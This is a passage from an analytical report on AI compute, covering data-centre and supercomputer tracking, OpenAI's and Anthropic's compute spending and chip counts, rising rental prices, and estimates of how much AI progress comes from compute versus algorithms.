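Coverage is also far from complete. In June 2026 Cottier compared 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the tracked sites with 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, and put coverage at 26%. That figure assumes installation took three months. If it took six, only about 16 million would have been running, and coverage would have been 32%. By September the records had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will reach at least 100 MW, so smaller ones are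 under-represented. The tracked total rises whenever Epoch AI finds another site, so it is a poor guide to world growth.

In late November 2026 the database listed 99 sites. Their computers could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW), or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. Average consumption at such sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

### A dataset of 500 supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* goes back further, to 2019. It counts a system if it is on a single campus, contains AI chips and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. It covers 501 such systems up to early 2025, found through web searches, company announcements and existing lists. Its growth rates are based on the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

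The 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. Chips per system and performance per chip contributed about equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year in constant dollars, and power demand doubled each year. A dollar therefore bought about 32% more performance each year, and higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That share is within the 61 to 77% range derived from cost estimates for single training runs.

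Systems owned by companies grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year. If training runs also became about 1.5 times as long each year, training compute would grow about fourfold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth estimated for the largest models. The hardware records and the training estimates are therefore broadly consistent, even though the largest machines grew much more slowly than the largest training runs.

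The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity and includes few TPUs, because Google publicises little about them. Its coverage is better for the machines that matter most for training, including about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The starting year also affects the result. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine built for science, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Between the two, performance grew only about 1.9-fold a year. The trend fitted to all 57 systems gives less weight to Summit, which was far ahead of most other systems of its time.

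### The largest single site

Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), according to Epoch AI. Google's site at Papillion held the record first, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 1 took it in September 2024 with 100,000. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025. Microsoft and Meta also held the record before Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026.

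Colossus 2 holds the current record, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, is second with 1.02 million, followed by New Carlisle with 0.82 million. Since Colossus 1 in September 2024, the record has doubled every 6.9 months. The same calculation gave 7.5 months before Colossus 2's latest expansion in November, so a single building phase can noticeably change the rate.

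The record for power has doubled only every ten months. The gap between the two rates implies that computing power per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Sites can also rank differently on power and computing power. In early November, New Carlisle could draw more power than Colossus 2 but had about a quarter less computing power, because its Trainium2 chips perform less computation per watt than Blackwell GPUs.

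Data-centre records show how much hardware is at one site, which sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a training run there. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and each needs chips for inference and experiments as well as training.

### Owners and custom chips

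Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of large AI machines. Their share of the performance in the supercomputer dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It ranks Google first because Google has its own TPUs in addition to Nvidia's chips.

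Each owner's share is less certain than the world total. Nvidia discloses only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and capital expenditure. A significant minority of chips has no identified owner, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Owners also rent out much of their compute, though Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories still use less than half of the world's compute. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI.

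Google's TPUs have gained market share, so far mostly from smaller suppliers. In the January 2026 sales table, their share of the computing power sold rose from 13% in the first quarter of 2024 to 20% in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's fell only slightly, from 62% to 61%.

In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65% more than in the quarter before. The total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom had shipped nearly as many TPUs a year earlier, about 780,000, but those provided only 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Almost all of the year's growth in computing power therefore came from more powerful chips.

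That quarter looks more like a recovery after a switch to a new chip than a sudden gain on Nvidia. If world sales grew 2.5-fold over the year, they reached about 9.7 million H100-equivalents, and TPUs still made up about a fifth of them. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has revised its estimates of TPU capacity by more than a third.

Custom chips are also spreading beyond the companies that design them for their own data centres. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, and is buying over 400,000 of them rather than renting them from Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's shipments of custom accelerators more than tripled in a year. Broadcom has also developed a chip called Jalapeno with OpenAI. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, said that running leading models on Jalapeno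 costs half as much as on a GPU.

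## Company accounts: how much compute AI research budgets buy

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so it is hard to estimate either company's compute from chip sales or satellite images. Better evidence comes from their statements to investors, regulatory filings and press reports of leaked documents. On this evidence, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Only part of that growth went to research, because a rising share went to serving users. In 2026, higher rents also began to reduce how much compute each dollar bought.

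### Converting power into chips

OpenAI has disclosed how much capacity its data centres had at the close of each year: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. To convert these figures into chip counts, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay between sale and installation.

An H100 draws about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server, and a GB200 draws 1,833. Other computing equipment adds roughly 14%, which brings the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip, and a Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The mix therefore provides:

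**(1.48 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 watts + 2,090 watts) ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt**

Allowing for errors in OpenAI's own figure raises the estimate from 1,900 megawatts to 1,950, which gives about 1.84 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The model's result is probably lower mainly because it also includes older A100s, which do much less computation per watt.

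The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only the computing equipment. If it does include overheads, the power available to the chips is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and the total could be little more than a million.

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, but its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates its computing power for the three years at 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. Computing power per megawatt rose from about 515 H100-equivalents to 920.

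### Converting dollars into chips

Spending provides a second estimate of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that rate by the likely rental price, which works out to about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The estimates from spending and power agree well for 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when they are 506,000 and 384,000 H100-equivalents respectively.

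Anthropic started much smaller than OpenAI and has grown faster. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | OpenAI's compute spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | |
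| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | |
| All of 2026 | | about $50 billion (planned) |

Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its filings for a stock-market listing, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports. The half-year total is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The figures from the filings include infrastructure, which the earlier ones may leave out. OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman.

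Compute is Anthropic's largest cost. In 2025 it made up about 70% of total expenses, which Epoch AI puts at $9.7 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on staff in the third quarter of 2026.

Converting Anthropic's spending into chips is harder than converting OpenAI's. In a leaked memo to investors, described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI estimated Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper to rent. The capacity figure is also a competitor's estimate, though OpenAI had more reason to understate it than to exaggerate it, because the memo was meant to show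 OpenAI's advantage.

Based on the 1.4 GW power figure, Epoch AI estimates, with wide margins, that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Amazon's Indiana site alone accounts for about 470,000 of them, so a total near a million is plausible. Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 for the end of 2024 is based on spending instead, so some of the apparent 5.7-fold growth may come from the change of method.

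Anthropic has also signed contracts for much more compute. Its amended filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year now. One more year of fourfold growth would take spending to $160 billion, so Anthropic would need many more contracts to stay on its recent trend. Some existing contracts could also end early. For example, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice (龙, *IPO前的军备竞赛*).

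### Five developers' share of world compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends these estimates to the five developers that probably have the most compute. The figures below come from the current version of Epoch's model. They are in millions of H100-equivalents and include compute used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
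| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Total | 1.5 | 6.1 | |

The five developers' total for 2025 is 38% of the compute running worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% if they take two. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from the chips those companies bought, and correcting for this reduces the 51% to about 47%. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

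The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the weakest. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's models. Epoch AI has to guess DeepMind's share of each half, and estimates that DeepMind uses between a third and two-thirds of Google's total. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its range for the laboratory's share, 33 to 80%, "pretty rough". Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers. Counting that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, which would raise the five developers' share by about three percentage points.

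The rest of the world's AI compute serves recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies that run open models, and work on images, biology and robotics. The leading developers are taking a growing share of the total. Their combined compute rose about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. They can keep growing faster than the world's stock only until they use all of it.

### Experiments, final training runs and users

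A developer's total compute is considerably larger than its research compute. About a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to inference, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. In 2025 the split between inference and research was roughly even.

Given OpenAI's reported spending, these shares imply that spending on research compute rose 1.6-fold, from about $5.1 billion to $8.2 billion, while spending on inference rose almost fivefold. Research would have received about $12 billion in 2025 if it had kept its three-quarters share. The computing power used for research grew faster than the spending, roughly tripling from 290,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, if the same shares apply to OpenAI's capacity at the end of each year.

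Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Even a very large training run uses only a small part of a year's research compute. At 40% utilisation, 870,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 22 training runs as large as Grok 4's.

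More recent figures come from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share for AI-driven research may be rising quickly across the industry. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Some inference therefore now counts as research and competes with experiments for the same chips.

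User demand can reduce the compute available for research because both use the same chips, and adding more takes months. When demand jumps, a developer can take chips from research, limit customers' usage or pay more for extra capacity. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that developers resist giving inference a larger share of compute because the purpose of their revenue is to persuade investors to fund better models. A developer that mostly served existing models would effectively be a cloud company.

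Serving users competes with research for compute most strongly in the short run, because the revenue it brings in also funds research. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, to an annual rate of more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Without that revenue, neither company could have raised its compute budget so fast.

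### Demand and supply in 2026

By spring 2026 demand appeared to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, and an outside estimate put growth across all providers at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

Comparing the levels of demand and capacity is much harder. Epoch AI estimated that potential demand from software engineers would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The top of that range is well within its estimate of world capacity for short requests but eight times its estimate for long ones, so any shortage would affect coding agents first.

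These growth rates probably exaggerate the imbalance. A token from a small model takes far less compute than one from a large model, and nobody knows how the mix has changed. The supply estimate also assumes the model stays the same, although developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute. Li later put growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold, higher than the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI used in spring.

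Prices and rationing are stronger evidence of a shortage than token counts, because they reflect what buyers could get. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year, which was still not enough to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

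### Buying chips and renting them

Chip rental prices rose even though each dollar spent on new chips bought more computing power every year. After a 30% increase, a renter with a fixed budget could afford 23% fewer hours on the same chip. Spot prices, which customers pay when renting without a long contract, rose at least 40% from a low in February, enough to cut those hours by 29%.

A chip's rental and purchase prices can move separately because rent depends on current demand for computing, while the purchase price depends mostly on what Nvidia or another designer charges. When compute is short, owners can raise rents on chips they have already paid for. Before 2026, rents fell, with one-year H100 contracts going from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024.

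Renters may not benefit much from better chips either. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that three-year contracts cost $1.30 an hour for an H100, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. Per H100-equivalent at 8-bit precision, that is $1.30 for the GB200 and almost $1.60 for the GB300, so moving to the new generation saved renters nothing on the same work. It could still save money on inference, where Blackwell's lead is much larger.

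By 2026 customers who needed a lot of capacity quickly were paying much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwell chips. That comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the contract prices of August 2025. The terms may differ in other ways, but Google agreed to this price even though it is the largest owner of AI chips.

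Long contracts protect developers from higher rents for a while, because the increases affect only new capacity. Five-year contracts are typical, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic was exposed because it needed new capacity faster than its long-term suppliers could build it. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year contracts, according to its filing. Compute rose from 48% to 58% of its revenue, and the company went from an operating profit in the previous quarter to a loss.

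Anthropic's $9.9 billion therefore does not translate into a definite number of chips. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, it would pay for 3.0 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. If the short-term half instead cost $4.50, as in Google's deal, the total would be 2.0 million. Until 2025, a developer's compute tended to grow faster than its spending, because computing kept getting cheaper. In 2026, compute may grow more slowly than spending. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI will more than triple its computing power if it triples its spending as planned.

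Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, uses chips that its parent company owns and, in many cases, designs. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs Google less than $1 an hour, compared with the $1.70 that OpenAI's accounts imply for 2025. A research dollar at DeepMind would then buy at least 70% more compute than one at OpenAI. A rise in rental prices would also reduce how much compute OpenAI can buy with its budget, but would not affect DeepMind.

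### Compute per researcher

More compute lets each researcher test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale. According to one published pair of growth rates, OpenAI's experiment compute grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff grew 2.3-fold. Compute per employee therefore grew about 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 17 or 18 months.

This is weak evidence. It covers one company, which does not regularly publish either quantity, and staff numbers are a poor substitute for researcher numbers when a company is also hiring salespeople. Other figures give different results. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* extrapolates OpenAI's workforce to 7,400 people in 2027 and 37,000 in 2030, or growth of only 1.7-fold a year. The calculation from OpenAI's spending and power implies that research compute tripled in 2025. Compute per employee was very probably growing, but combining the lowest and highest of these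 rates puts its growth anywhere between 1.3-fold and 2.2-fold a year.

The effect on research depends on how well compute can replace people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that each limits the other: a laboratory short of chips leaves ideas untested, and one short of researchers runs out of good experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

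**Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

At the published growth rates for OpenAI, a year of staff growth would speed up software progress 1.6-fold and a year of compute growth 1.8-fold, or 2.8-fold together. Because the exponents are assumptions, the formula mainly shows that compute growth can matter as much as staff growth, even with a smaller exponent.

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

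University researchers have far less compute than researchers at leading AI companies. Suppose a group of ten has $1 million a year for compute, which would be a generous grant. At $2 an hour, it can rent 57 H100s all year, or about six per person. Carrying the extrapolation of OpenAI's workforce back to 2025 gives about 2,500 employees. That works out to roughly 350 H100-equivalents of research compute per employee, including those who do no research. Even DeepSeek-V3, which was cheap to train for a leading model, took as many GPU-hours as the university group could rent in nearly six years.

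Higher rents widen this gap. If rents rose 30%, the university group could rent only 44 H100s instead of 57, and it has no growing revenue to make up the difference. It could still study open models and try new methods on small ones, but it could not afford to test whether those methods work at the scale of the leading models.

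## Comparisons between models and between countries: how much compute explains

More compute makes models better. When a developer trains several models in the same way and varies only the compute, the models with more score higher. Compute's share of AI's overall progress is harder to estimate, because algorithms and data improved during the same years. Estimates for the best models range from about half to nine-tenths. Some algorithmic improvements would also have mattered much less if compute had not grown.

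### Models that differ mainly in compute

Comparing models requires a common measure of ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which predicts each test result as follows:

**Score = σ(α × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))**

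Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Fitting all the results together places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

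Meta's Llama models come close to a controlled experiment, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with much the same methods and data. The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the differences in compute follow from the models' parameter counts and numbers of training tokens.

| Smallest and largest model | Difference in compute | Difference in ECI | Points per tenfold compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
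| Llama 7B and 65B | 14-fold | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 10-fold | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 50-fold | 13.6 | 8 |

Many of these scores are uncertain by several points, so the slopes are rough. The slopes imply that a fivefold increase in training compute, about one year's growth, raises a score by 6 to 11 points by itself. GPT-4.5 is consistent with this estimate: it came two years after GPT-4, used roughly ten times the compute and scored 11 points higher, which leaves little of the gain to attribute to better algorithms.

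The relationship also holds between developers, though less tightly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, on training compute, release period and developer. They estimated that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, but compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the full sample. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

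For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, but that result depends on a doubtful estimate of how much their compute grew. Mertens and colleagues put the growth at nearly 5,000-fold, apparently measured from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken 4 × 10²⁷, twenty times Epoch AI's estimate. Using Epoch AI's figure reduces the growth to about 250-fold. That would lower compute's share of the combined gain from compute and industry-wide algorithmic progress from 81% to 73% on a logarithmic scale.

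A regression like this can't fully separate causes either, because developers with the most chips also tend to have more engineers and better data. The developer term accounts for a company's constant advantages, but not those that grow with its budget.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Researchers infer it from existing models because measuring it directly at the frontier would require training a very large model with outdated methods, which nobody would pay for.

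The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and accuracy at predicting text from Wikipedia and the *Wall Street Journal*. They then added time to the Chinchilla scaling law:

**L = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)ᵅ + B ÷ (effective data)ᵝ**

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. "Effective" parameters and data are the actual amounts multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the release date. If a 2022 model predicts text better than an equally large 2018 model trained on the same amount of data, then in the fit, these factors account for the difference. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, which other authors usually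 round to three.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, "effective compute" grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for log 5 ÷ log 15, or 59%, of that growth. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation for 2014 to 2023, when compute grew about a millionfold and algorithmic efficiency 22,000-fold, which puts compute's share at 58%.

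Another estimate uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average how much each factor reduces the predicted error when it is added before or after the others. By this method, compute and data account for 60 to 95% of the reduction, depending on which two models are compared. They account for 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

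The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues instead used benchmarks. It took the slope between compute and ability within the Llama generations and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. The central estimate is a sixfold algorithmic gain per year, but it depends heavily on the slope. The gain is fourfold with Llama 2's slope and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's, because a weaker effect of compute leaves more of the improvement to attribute to algorithms. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. On the central estimate, algorithms contributed 0.30 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained each year, so compute contributed slightly less than half.

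Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an older model falls. One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 used a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. For each level, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and none included more than eight models. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

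| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Compute's share if compute grows fivefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, leading models | 6-fold | 47% |
| Catch-up analysis | Cheapest model to match an older score | 16- to 60-fold | does not apply |

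Catch-up is faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. It can also train on the leader's output (distillation), which gives it some of the capability the leader needed compute to develop. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to distill. Using the 16- or 60-fold figure in the simple split would therefore understate how much compute contributes to the leaders' progress.

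The methods also measure different things. Tests of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text capture only the first phase of training, whereas benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning, reasoning and deliberate preparation for the tests. Reasoning models need less training compute to reach a given score because they use more compute to answer each question, which offsets part of the apparent saving. The estimated saving also depends on the starting model. Critics of the catch-up analysis suspected that large, inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had made the later savings look too large. Removing those two lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

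### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

The simple split treats compute and algorithms as independent, so that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Most of the innovations individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

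Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The most important was the switch around 2017 from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The ratio was about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget gives a ratio of 352, even for an early form of the transformer.

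The rise from 77 to 352 between 2017 and 2023 came from developers applying a 2017 invention with larger compute budgets, not from a new algorithm, though it looks like algorithmic progress. The other scale-dependent change, the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size and data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain at 3,360-fold, with these two changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At a tiny training budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware.

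These results depend on a large extrapolation. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Llama 2 70B, and the total is sensitive to small errors in the fitted slopes. The experiments also leave out better training data and everything invented after 2023. But the older estimate is also consistent with gains that depend on scale, a possibility Ho and colleagues warned of in 2024. They never observed a 22,000-fold saving between any two models, and versions of their equation in which the scaling exponents changed over time fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose.

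If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. The developer's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Extending the 63% rate into the future means assuming that compute will keep growing.

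Gains described as "algorithmic" can also include better data and better hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly breaks this down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient code. Only the factor of 5 is algorithmic progress in the narrow sense, equivalent to about 26% a year over seven years.

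The same essay warns against double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, the extra communication cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider would see more chips at the same utilisation and credit the whole improvement to compute. Adding the two accounts would count the 1.5-fold gain twice.

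Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. An idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test, so a laboratory has to run large experiments to discover it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of experiment compute as a possible limit on algorithmic progress, separate from a shortage of training compute.

How tight that limit is depends on whether more research labour can make up for fewer chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace another and zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it with two models, using data on leading AI companies. Labour easily replaces compute in the baseline model, but the elasticity is close to zero in the other, which allows for the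 rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which assumes an elasticity of one, doubling the research staff without adding chips would speed up progress by 46%. At an elasticity of zero, doubling the staff would not speed up progress at all if chips were already the limit.

Both estimates rest on little data, and the true value probably lies between the extremes. But unless labour can replace compute almost perfectly, algorithmic progress would also slow if compute stopped growing, so the 59% in the simple split understates how much progress would be lost.

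### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The strongest evidence against a simple link between compute and ability is an acceleration that began in 2024. In September of that year OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The highest ECI score had risen 6 points a year among earlier kinds of model, but it rose 14 points a year among reasoning models until June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The trend for reasoning models also started about 5 points above the earlier trend.

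Compute growth did not jump in the same way. Training compute kept to its earlier trend, and growth in chip sales slowed. Based on the Llama slopes, another 8 points a year would have required training compute to grow 17- to 50-fold annually, and no record of hardware or training runs shows growth near that rate.

One reading is that reasoning was a new method that got more out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o, o1's counterpart without reasoning, would have needed nine times the pre-training compute to gain as much on a set of graduate-level science questions as o1 gained from reasoning training. The inputs are better known for DeepSeek. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only 18% more training compute and raised its ECI score from 133.1 to 139.7. Based on the Llama slopes, ordinary training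 would have needed about three to seven times the compute for the same gain.

The other reading is that compute still drove the gains but shifted to uses that the usual totals don't show. Developers could increase compute for reinforcement learning many times over before it noticeably raised total training compute. Reasoning models also use far more compute per answer, none of which counts as training. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the acceleration may be temporary because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low base.

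The timing counts somewhat against the temporary version. At the quoted rate of tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning would have caught up with pre-training within about eight months, and the easy gains should have run out in 2025. But ability was still rising at the faster rate in mid-2026. However, developers may have scaled up more slowly than the quoted rate, and by mid-2026 they also had much more inference capacity.

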